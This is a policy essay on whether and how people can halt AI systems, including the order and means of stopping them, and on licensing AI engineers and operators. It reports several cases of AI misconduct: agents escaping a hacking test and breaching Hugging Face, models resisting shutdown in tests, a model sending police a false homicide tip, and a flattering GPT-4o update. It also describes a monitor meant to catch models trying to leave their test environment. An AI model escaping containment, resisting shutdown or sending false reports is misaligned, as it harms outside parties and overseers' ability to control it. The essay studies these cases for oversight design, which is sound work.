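Even a well-judged policy can look foolish because serious failures are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that the triage system is dangerous on 1 shift in 1,000. The nurse recognizes the danger 90 percent of the time, and on 5 percent of the safe shifts she wrongly believes that something is wrong. Over 100,000 shifts at many hospitals, the numbers would look like this:

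| | Dangerous shifts | Safe shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse halts the system** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **Nurse leaves it on** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

At the earlier prices, the 5,085 halts cost about $1.02 billion and prevent $1.8 billion of harm, a net gain of roughly $780 million. About 98 percent of them are false alarms, more than 55 for each real danger, which would tempt any manager to take the stop control away. The halts are still worth their cost because an alarm means a 1.8 percent chance of real danger, above the 1 percent threshold. But the margin is thin, and the halts would cost more than they saved if the nurse raised false alarms on more than about 9 percent of safe shifts.

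The protected and licensed nurse had a threshold of 2.4 percent, so if she understood that the chance was only 1.8 percent, she would leave the system on every time, and the hospital would lose the whole benefit. A written trigger could solve this by requiring a halt whenever certain signs appear. A nurse who follows the rule hasn't made a personal misjudgment, so nobody can fairly blame her for the 98 percent of halts that turn out to be unnecessary.

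A quick second opinion would also help. Suppose a physician checks each alarm within a few minutes and dismisses nine in ten of the false ones and one in ten of the real ones. Of the 5,085 alarms, about 580 would lead to a halt, and 81 of those would be real. The net gain would almost double, to about $1.5 billion, and 14 percent of halts would be justified instead of 2 percent. This assumes that the delay does no harm and that the physician doesn't repeat the nurse's mistakes, which could happen if both rely on the same screen.

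The result also depends heavily on what a halt costs. If the staff regularly practice ranking patients by hand and a halt costs only $20,000, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1 percent, even if the nurse is wrong very often. If they have lost the skill and a halt costs $2 million in delayed treatment, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Her unchecked alarm has only a 1.8 percent chance of being right, so it would then be a reason to call for help and leave the system running until someone had looked.

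## Can one person halt an AI system completely and in time?

One person usually can't halt an AI system completely, and often can't do it in time. A person who supervises an AI agent can normally stop only the part that her employer controls, and the agent's earlier actions keep having effects elsewhere. People can also be slow to act. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in trading because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes while its staff looked for the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped the tests in which its agents had broken into another company's systems, but took nine more days to find and shut down the last copy of the models involved.

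### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent has at least two parts. A model produces instructions, and an ordinary computer program carries them out by sending emails, changing records or calling other software. The two often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt such a system:

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt there doesn't stop |
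|---|---|---|
| **The model's output** | Provider | Instructions the model has already produced |
| **Connections to tools** | Deployer | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| **The program's server** | Deployer or cloud company | The model, and any new copy of the program on another server |
| **The model's servers** | Provider | The program, with requests to its tools already on their way |
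| **The processors** | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| **The power supply** | Utility or data center | Everything the agent has already set in motion elsewhere |

In a hypothetical case, a medical supply wholesaler uses an agent to reorder stock. The purchasing clerk who supervises it notices an order for 40,000 boxes of gloves instead of the usual 400. She has stop authority, so she cuts the agent's connection to the ordering system, and no more orders go out through that system.

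By then, suppliers have accepted eleven oversized orders, and one supplier has loaded a truck. The agent has also scheduled a second batch for six o'clock, which the company's scheduling software will send whether or not the agent is running. In the stock database, the agent has changed the normal order size for gloves from 400 to 40,000. The wholesaler's old inventory software, which doesn't use AI, reads that number every night and will repeat the mistake tomorrow.

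The clerk could try the other places, but most are out of her reach, and stopping the system at any of them would not bring back the truck. If she persuaded the provider to stop the model, the program could still carry out the instructions it had already received. Her IT department could shut down the program's server, which would keep the program from trying again by email unless somebody had set it to restart on another machine. Cutting the power might destroy the logs she needs to identify the eleven orders.

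Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. That would make stopping the default, but somebody would still need good evidence to decide whether to renew. Perez found no law in force that covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover them either.

It can also be hard to know whether a halt has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. If nobody confirms that the first control worked, the clerk could similarly make things worse by trying others. Perez points out that the EU AI Act's notification duties don't require anybody to confirm that a dangerous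 system has stopped running.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a reliable stop can't depend on the agent's cooperation. It should use accounts and connections that the agent can't change.

### Stopping in the right order

An abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure and reactive materials inside a chemical plant, so engineers write the shutdown sequence in advance. Trained operators follow it, and automatic valves, pressure relief and physical containment back them up. Under American workplace safety law, a court that halts a dangerous operation must let the people needed for a "safe and orderly" shutdown stay to carry it out. Machinery standards also distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

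Switching off a machine can cause a disaster when people don't know what depends on it, as happened in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

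An AI system can also have a hidden function like this. If the hospital's triage system also reminds staff to recheck waiting patients every half hour, turning off the ranking might end the reminders as well. The nurse would then need someone to take over the rechecks before or immediately after she switched off the ranking.

The purchasing clerk also needs to act in a set order. She should first block new orders and the six o'clock batch, then save the logs, and then call the suppliers, starting with the one whose truck is about to leave. After that she can restore the old order size in the database. If she closes the agent's account first, she may lose the only account from which the suppliers accept cancellations. If she shuts down the program while it is moving stock between two warehouses, the database may show the gloves in neither warehouse.

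The company should work all this out before it starts using the agent, since the clerk can't be expected to do so while a truck is leaving. Perez found no AI law or standard that specifies the order in which a stop should happen, and only one measure, from China, that requires a provider to keep the records.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A system that trades stocks can do great damage in an afternoon. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces a trading failure there to a routine software update. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the markets. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight did not require a second technician to check the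 work.

At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff emails about an error involving the old function. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server didn't register that customer orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account combined trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

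Knight's technology team tried to fix the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The SEC faulted Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, the staff tried to repair the fault instead of first disconnecting the system, which would have given them time to find the cause. A kill function like the one EU rules now require would have made disconnecting easier, but somebody would still have had to decide to use it.

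Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up steadily, someone who disconnected the system after five minutes would have saved the firm roughly $400 million. An automatic cutoff could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew fast enough, on average, to pass $2 million in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

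### When an automatic cutoff is better

The job of stopping a dangerous rocket flight has been moving from people to automatic systems. If a rocket veers toward a populated area, there may be only seconds to destroy it. For decades, a trained safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. The onboard systems replacing that officer compare the rocket's position with limits that safety staff set before launch, and end the flight if the rocket crosses them. SpaceX has used such a system on its Falcon 9 rockets since 2017.

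That same year, safety officials destroyed the first Electron, a Rocket Lab rocket, about four minutes after launch because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket was flying normally, and Rocket Lab traced the problem to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. One advantage of an onboard system is that it wouldn't have needed that equipment. But a quick automatic decision isn't enough if the stop itself works badly. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system triggered the destruct charges, but the rocket took about 40 more seconds to break up.

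An automatic cutoff suits rockets because instruments can measure their position, safety staff can draw the limits on a map, and a delay can kill people. It is less suitable for triage, since no instrument can reliably detect that a man with chest pain is in the wrong place in line. It could still catch simpler faults, such as a frozen feed of patients' vital signs, and leave the rest to the nurse.

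Whether an automatic cutoff is worth having depends on how fast the harm grows and how often the cutoff stops the system needlessly. Suppose the wholesaler limits the size of its agent's orders, and the limit delays 20 legitimate orders a year at a cost of $500 each, or $10,000 a year. A serious fault occurs once every five years, and the clerk takes ten minutes longer than the limit to stop it. If the fault costs $10,000 a minute, waiting for the clerk costs $100,000 per fault, or $20,000 a year on average, so the limit is worth having. If the fault costs $1,000 a minute, waiting costs only $2,000 a year, and the wholesaler should leave the decision to the clerk. The break-even point is $5,000 a minute. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, 2,000 times that rate.

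A company can also combine an automatic stop with human review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to leave a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Software makes the fast decision to stop, so the person has time to investigate before deciding whether to restart.

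Automatic cutoffs also need protection from tampering. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that safely shut down the plant. They found it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. An agent's cutoff should therefore run separately from the agent, with its own access controls.

### The intrusion that the victim stopped first

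Neither a person nor a cutoff can stop a problem that nobody has detected. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the victim's staff stopped the intrusion first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs. The staff then closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, all without knowing which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

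That protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents. Six days after the intrusion ended, agents in OpenAI's tests were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **June 27** | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
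| **July 5** | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline after an outage |
| **July 7** | Hacking tests resume |
| **July 8** | Agents reach the public internet |
| **July 11–13** | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| **July 16** | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| **July 19** | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| **July 20** | OpenAI stops the tests and finds the connection to Hugging Face |
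| **July 23** | Staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of models |
| **July 25** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it |
| **July 29** | OpenAI shuts down one more copy that it had missed |

The on-call staff got an alert on June 27 and correctly traced it to the hacking test, but they advised against stopping. Under the half-hour rule OpenAI announced in August, they would probably have had to pause the test, because they couldn't have shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

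A pause on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion, though. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the agents reached the internet the day after the tests resumed. At the time, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. The decision to restart therefore seems at least as important as the decision not to stop, and whoever made it lacked important information.

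Experienced staff in older industries have misread alarms too. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. Staff attributed it to a familiar problem with liquid in the pipes, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. At both companies, people could have stopped the process but misunderstood the warning.

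### Three months and 81 days

Anthropic took far longer to detect a problem in its own hacking tests than to stop them. On July 23, it began reviewing the test records, found signs that Claude might have accessed the internet, and stopped all such tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. In a letter to the company, Members of Congress noted that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Weekly reviews of the records might have cut the delay from months to days.

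The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police was even harder to stop in time because it was a single act. Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) dates it to July 18. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

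The spam filter did more to limit the harm than anyone at Anthropic. Halting the model one second after it submitted the form would have been too late, because the police already had the message. Requiring approval before the model sent anything to an outside website could have prevented the submission. Once an act like this has happened, correcting it quickly may be more useful than halting the model quickly. An employee who noticed the same day could have phoned the police before a detective spent time on the tip.

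### What the operator needs

The purchasing clerk's stop authority is of little use unless she has access to the systems that the agent uses. She needs her own account with permission to revoke the agent's credentials, block its orders and cancel its scheduled tasks, and the account has to work on weekends. The system also has to verify that a command comes from her, because otherwise an impostor could use the stop control to sabotage the company. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

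The company should test the whole procedure, not just the button. It could give the agent a few dummy orders, have the clerk halt it, and check the next morning whether anything still went out. That would reveal the six o'clock batch and the changed order size before either could do damage. It would also show how long each step takes when the usual IT specialist is on vacation. The failure of a kill switch at OpenAI in September is a good reason to run this test before a real emergency.

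She also needs logs of every order, scheduled task and database change, including the value that each change replaced. With these, she could restore the order size for gloves in a minute instead of searching the database for mistakes she might not recognize. The company should store the logs where the agent can't alter them and cutting its power won't erase them, in a form that someone who isn't a programmer can read. Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which it managed in hours only by using AI. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own machines. A company that expects to rely on AI in an emergency should also test whether the model will do the work.

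The remaining steps depend on other firms. Perez proposes binding everyone whose cooperation a stop requires to a plan agreed before the system goes into use. No AI law he surveyed obliges companies that share a deployment to help one another stop it. The EU AI Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but only so that the provider can comply with the Act. Goodwill may not be enough in an emergency. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

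A contract could give the clerk a 24-hour number for the provider and require the provider to cut off the agent within, say, fifteen minutes and confirm the cutoff. Suppliers could agree to hold unusually large orders for an hour and let her cancel orders by phone. The hospital could ask its triage provider for similar terms, although a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get them. Without them, it would have to plan for a night when the provider doesn't answer. The nurse would need to be able to disconnect the system locally, and her colleagues would still need to know how to rank patients by hand.

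## Should the people who build and run high-risk AI be licensed?

Chinmayi Sharma's 2025 proposal would require engineers who build commercial AI to hold a license, which a tribunal of their peers could revoke. It is probably the most developed case for licensing individuals in AI, but only part of it applies to the people who supervise these systems. An American licensing exam for software engineers ended in 2019 because too few people took it. Economists who study other occupations generally find that licensing raises pay and keeps people out of the occupation, and a few find that it also makes the service safer.

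### Sharma's proposal

Sharma begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict how the disease would spread. Some took only four weeks to build, test and deploy. A later review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. She thinks this happened because some engineers don't know how to build better systems and others have employers who tell them not to.

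Under her plan, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a license, while academic research and open-source work could be exempt. A federal board would decide borderline cases, such as whether people who compile training data or test models also need a license. Applicants would complete standardized training and prove their competence. Few AI degrees now require courses in safety, security or ethics, so universities would have to add them.

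License holders would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards, written separately for fields such as medicine. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, drafting criteria and testing them in practice. She finds today's AI standards thin by comparison.

Under Sharma's proposal, colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could order more training, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the license. She would also make one person responsible for the whole product. Her precedent is the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The lead engineer argued that others were responsible for the faulty part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and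 held that the engineer who approves the final design with their seal is responsible for all of it. Whoever approved an AI product would likewise be responsible for everything from its training data to the final safety tests.

The license would also give engineers grounds to refuse an order. A hospital can't make a physician see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment, because the physician would be committing malpractice. Similarly, if the profession prohibited releasing highly capable models for anyone to download, Meta couldn't make its engineers release one. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, so they would have a financial reason not to give such orders. An engineer who fell out with her employer would keep her license and could start her own company.

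The standards could also protect an engineer in court. Courts usually judge professionals by the accepted practice of their field, so a doctor who follows a respected approach has a defense even if the patient dies. If a standard required engineers to pause a training job whenever its monitoring failed, an engineer who did so would have a similar defense, even if nothing turned out to be wrong.

### From building to supervising

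Sharma's main reason for licensing builders doesn't apply to the nurse who supervises the triage system. Engineers can prevent harm while designing a system, and Sharma argues that inspecting a finished product comes too late. The nurse receives a finished product. An exam might help her notice a bad ranking, but it wouldn't let her repair the model.

Other parts of the argument do apply. Patients can't judge the competence of the person supervising triage any more than they can judge a surgeon's, and employers don't always train their staff. Sharma cites a government report that found the FBI had given 200 agents access to face recognition software, but only 10 of them (5 percent) had completed the training, which reduces false identifications. A license would have kept the other 190 from using the software, but so would locking each account until its owner had finished the training, which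 would be much cheaper.

A professional license doesn't prevent automation bias either. Sharma mentions a study in which physicians kept following an AI system's advice after learning that it was wrong. They had passed difficult exams in medicine, but not in supervising software. An exam for AI operators would have to test that skill directly, for instance by giving the nurse a simulated shift with 200 rankings and a few planted errors.

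Many operators already hold a license for their underlying job. A second license for the nurse would mean a second board, which might punish her for a decision the nursing board considered correct. The wholesaler's purchasing clerk has no license, but ordering too many gloves does too little harm to justify creating one. A new license would add most for the fairly small group of operators whose jobs are dangerous and not yet licensed, such as remote staff who help driverless cars.

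### What engineers' organizations want

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed American engineers, who put their seal on designs for structures such as bridges. It has argued that these engineers should also help certify that self-driving vehicles are safe. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an NSPE magazine article by the licensed engineer Steve Yates, describes the kind of problem they might catch.

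In 2023, the autonomous trucks at an Australian coal mine lost contact with their central control system. An excavator operator working among them lowered his bucket and got out of his cab. As he was walking back, the connection returned, and a truck started moving by itself and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates advises engineers who review such designs to ask what governs the machine when its network fails, and to record a defect if there is no answer. He wants the machine itself to run the rules that limit its AI system. A licensed engineer could refuse to seal a design in which trucks restart without anyone checking where people are standing.

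Computing bodies have mostly preferred voluntary measures. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members should report risks and accept only work they are competent to do. The ACM's most severe penalty is expulsion, which doesn't stop anyone from writing software. IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronics engineers, runs a voluntary program called CertifAIEd that assesses AI products against ethical criteria. BCS, the British computing society, went further in 2023 by calling for everyone in a high-stakes technology job, particularly in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards.

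These organizations all stand to gain from their positions. A rule requiring licensed engineers would create work for NSPE's members, and BCS already sells professional registration. They may still be right, but a legislature should ask for evidence that their credentials reduce harm.

### The exam that 81 people took

Texas became the first US state to license software engineers in 1998. No exam for them existed, so the state at first licensed experienced applicants without one. In 1999 ACM's governing council decided that licensing was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software, because the field had no settled body of knowledge. Critics also pointed out that the general exam for aspiring engineers covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which most programmers never use. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to define what software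 engineers should know, partly because the project had become linked to licensing.

The IEEE Computer Society carried on, and several state boards wanted a proper exam. The national council that writes American engineering exams first offered one in software engineering in 2013. It drew 81 candidates over five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. The council ended the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

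ACM's critics could say that the exam never had a fair chance. Most states, including Texas, don't require a license for engineers who work on their own employer's products, so most software developers had no reason to take the exam. The figure of 81 therefore reflects low demand for an optional license, and is almost no evidence of what a compulsory one would have done for software. The exam that American regulators require of people who design trading algorithms survives because those people can't do the job without passing it.

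The exemption also affects Sharma's plan, because most AI engineers work on their employers' products, and American engineering law usually requires no license for that work. Congress would have to require licenses for AI engineers, even though most states have declined to require them for engineers who design cars and kitchen appliances.

### Is there enough to examine?

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, doubts that the approach would work for AI engineers, because their field is young and they disagree about standards. Sharma replies that their disagreement is a reason to create a profession, which would force its members to agree on more. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and lawyers and accountants have had to adapt to new technology without waiting for perfect rules.

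Her reply is convincing for basic mistakes. The pandemic tools failed partly because developers used bad data and weak methods, and an exam could easily cover both. Her reply is much less convincing for the newest models. No board could write a sound exam question about how to prove that a model won't resist shutdown, because researchers have no accepted method.

Writing the syllabus also takes time. The IEEE Computer Society published the third version of its guide to software engineering knowledge in 2014 and the fourth in 2024, and ChatGPT appeared in between. If AI engineers took six years over their standards, as the psychiatrists did, the first edition would describe models that hardly anyone still used. The field is also speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast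 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

To keep up with model updates, the regulator could split the exam and test only the subjects that change slowly. After each major update, the employer would give a short practical test on the new version, and the regulator would check a sample of the results. A nurse, for example, might spend half an hour ranking simulated patients alongside the updated system. This is close to how American reactor operators keep their licenses, except that an AI provider might update its model every few weeks. A hospital that couldn't test its staff that often would have to accept fewer updates.

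As the pace increases and AI does more of the research, an engineer's license covers a smaller share of the work that goes into a product. Sharma's rule about the final approval would still identify a responsible person. But someone who approves the output of several hundred AI agents can't have read most of it, and might reasonably refuse the job.

### Is competence what fails?

A licensing exam helps only if people cause harm because they lack knowledge. Lack of knowledge was the problem with the pandemic tools, and probably with the untrained FBI agents. It was less of a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released even though its testers had noticed that something was off.

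People who pass demanding exams can still ignore what they learned. Airline crews, for example, sometimes land from approaches they should break off. The engineers responsible for the Hyatt Regency were already licensed when its walkway collapsed. Missouri revoked two of their licenses, which kept them from practicing there, but only after the collapse had killed people in the lobby.

The training that licensing requires may prevent accidents we never see. Pilots, for example, might land safely from poor approaches because their training is so good, and untrained pilots would do much worse. But regulators can require training and regular tests without creating a license, as California does in its refineries, so the license itself adds only the threat of losing it.

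### Who controls the outcome?

Sharma calls individual engineers the people with the actual power to shape AI. This is right in one sense, since people have to approve a model's training, but executives set the deadlines and decide what to release. At Anthropic, two officers approve the company's riskiest plans. If an engineer refuses to skip a safety test, a colleague may run the release without her, much as Whirlpool could have sent two other men onto the screen.

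Licensing would make that harder, because the colleague would also have a license to lose. How much harder depends on how clear the standard is. Sharma wants to allow minority opinions as long as a respected school of thought supports them, which is sensible in a young science. But it also means a company needs only one licensed engineer who sincerely believes the release is safe, and with thousands to choose from, it will usually find one.

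A binding rule such as "no release until the model has passed this test" would constrain the company more than a general duty of care would. But a legislature could impose that rule on the company directly. The engineer's license would then mainly be a second layer of enforcement, useful when the company is willing to break the rule but its staff are not.

Another option is to license the executives who make the decisions. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The same approach in AI would cover a few dozen executives instead of tens of thousands of engineers, and it would apply to anyone in that group who tells an engineer to skip a test.

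The nurse has more control over the outcome than most engineers, but only at one moment. If the hospital has given her a working stop control, she can use it without a colleague's agreement.

### Would a license make anyone independent?

Licensing is only part of the reason doctors are relatively independent of the companies that employ them. Many American states also prohibit ordinary companies from controlling doctors' medical decisions, a rule known as the ban on the corporate practice of medicine. Lawyers have similar protection, since most states don't let outside investors own law firms. Licensed AI engineers would have no such rule to protect them, and would depend on their employer for their salary, shares and the computers they work on.

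A license would still make it easier for an engineer to object, because "I could lose my license" sounds less like an accusation than "I think this is dangerous". Workers in the gas industry have said that a formal policy makes it easier to stop a job for the same reason. A license would help most where the standard is specific, since an engineer who can cite only a duty to consider the public interest will end up arguing about what the public interest is.

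Portability helps more when there are more employers. The nurse could probably find work at another hospital, where her license would be just as valid. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and if an engineer publicly refused an order at one, the others might not hire her. Sharma expects licensed engineers to start rival firms. That is realistic for someone who builds triage software, but much less so for someone whose next model would need billions of dollars in chips.

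Protection from dismissal would help most of these people more than a license would. The law could forbid a company to punish an engineer for refusing to breach a published safety rule, whether or not she has a license. But she would have to win in court, while a license would put some pressure on her employer beforehand, so there is a reasonable case for having both.

### What licensing does to quality, pay and entry

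American economists have studied licensing for decades, mostly in occupations such as dentistry, teaching and home repair. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that a license is associated with about 18 percent higher pay. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent.

The results for quality are less encouraging. A 2015 White House review of twelve studies found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more in those states.

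Midwives are the best example of licensing improving safety. American states and cities began to license them at different times between 1900 and 1940, so D. Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare places before and after the change. They reported in 2020 that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. One likely explanation is that doctors already knew how to prevent many infections, but some midwives hadn't learned the methods. If so, licensing worked because it spread proven knowledge, and AI operators don't yet have much of that.

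In 2023, Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated the costs and benefits of licensing. Consumers valued the work of licensed people more, which offset about 80 percent of the higher prices, but licensing an occupation still destroyed about 12 percent of its total value to workers and consumers. They studied occupations that only some states license, so their estimate doesn't apply to surgeons, whom every state licenses, or airline pilots, whom the federal government licenses.

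Sharma accepts part of this criticism. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is hard to defend. But she points out that even severe critics of licensing accept it where customers can't judge quality. To keep AI engineers from putting their own interests ahead of the public's, she would put as many outsiders as engineers on the licensing board and let an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. She would also give the board a proper budget, because state medical boards often lack the staff to monitor doctors.

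A smaller workforce can make people less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlicensed overseer misses 40 of every 100 dangerous failures of the triage system. If licensing reduced that by 7 percent, the improvement seen among midwives, the overseer would miss about 37. But if the hospital couldn't find enough licensed nurses, the system would run unwatched on some shifts, and every failure then would go unnoticed. The benefit would disappear once about 4.5 percent of shifts, or roughly one in 22, had no overseer. The hospital could switch the system off during those shifts, but then it would need enough staff to rank patients by hand.

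A practical test lasting a few hours would shrink the workforce much less than a degree requirement. So if regulators license AI operators, they should start with the shortest qualification that measurably increases the number of failures operators catch.

### Bills that punish or bar individuals

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) would, to some extent, license people. It would require a license for any company or individual that distributes a high-risk system and controls its development. The bill calls this party the "operator", so the term refers to the system's provider, not to a nurse who uses it. The secretary of state could refuse a license because of the ethics, experience or character of the applicant or anyone associated with it, but applicants would not have to take an exam.

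Some of its penalties would fall on individuals. If developers knew their system was probably high-risk and deliberately failed to register it, the secretary could bar everyone involved from future licenses. A barred engineer could apparently still work for a licensed company, though the company might then have trouble with its own license application. An employee who negligently let a high-risk system's source code spread beyond control would commit a crime, unless she did not know of the risk.

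The bill would also require every license holder to have controls that can "safely and indefinitely cease" the system's operation within a reasonable time, but it doesn't say who may use them. An outside ethics board of at least five people would review each system every year, but it would report to the state and couldn't halt a system itself. An earlier version from October 2023 died, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2023). Legilist's *A 3356* lists the current version in committee, with its latest action in January 2026.

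Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would rely on criminal law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bill's bans and dissolution for companies that do. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the most advanced systems would need federal approval before anyone could deploy them. The summary mentions no license for individuals.

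The threat of prison is a much stronger reason to refuse an order than the threat of a disciplinary hearing. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. But an engineer has to know which orders to refuse. According to Reason, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, fund or possess a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said current models can already automate AI research. The penalties also apply to reckless violations. Under such a law, a careful engineer at a leading company might feel she had to resign, and would get little guidance about what she could safely work on instead.

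### Licensing the machine

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model state law, would license companies to treat patients through AI. It goes furthest in treating the software itself as the professional. It sorts clinical AI by how independently it acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. At the third of its four levels, the AI carries out treatment under a licensed person who can intervene. At the fourth, no human needs to supervise each case.

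A company would start with a two-year provisional license. To get a full one, its system would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic. This standard measures patient outcomes, so it avoids the problem of writing an exam for operators. But good average results are little help in deciding what to do when an update breaks the system, and the bill doesn't name an employee who may shut the service down.

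The bill also makes later restrictions difficult. Any rule limiting what these systems may do would need a two-thirds majority of a nine-member advisory board that includes four licensed clinicians. If all nine voted, four members could block a rule that the other five wanted. The Cicero Institute defends this requirement as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. Nonalgorithmic responds that the bill's cap on damages and its insurance requirements serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both concerns are reasonable, and a board that decided by simple majority and had fewer members from either industry would address them better.

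In AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, nurses and physicians object that such systems could replace licensed clinicians and weaken protection for patients. AFT is a union that represents health workers, so it has an interest in protecting their jobs as well as patients. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* would have put a new "board of autonomous medical practice" in charge of these licenses. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, describes a bill that would do almost the reverse, barring chatbots from giving substantive advice that a human would need a license to give.

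The triage system might not be covered by the Cicero bill. The bill excludes software that only advises a licensed clinician who keeps full authority over the decision, and the hospital could argue that its nurse is such a clinician. Yet the bill's summary table requires a license for AI that gives advice in urgent cases. If the exclusion took precedence, the nurse's authority would exempt the hospital from the license even if she could not turn the ranking off.

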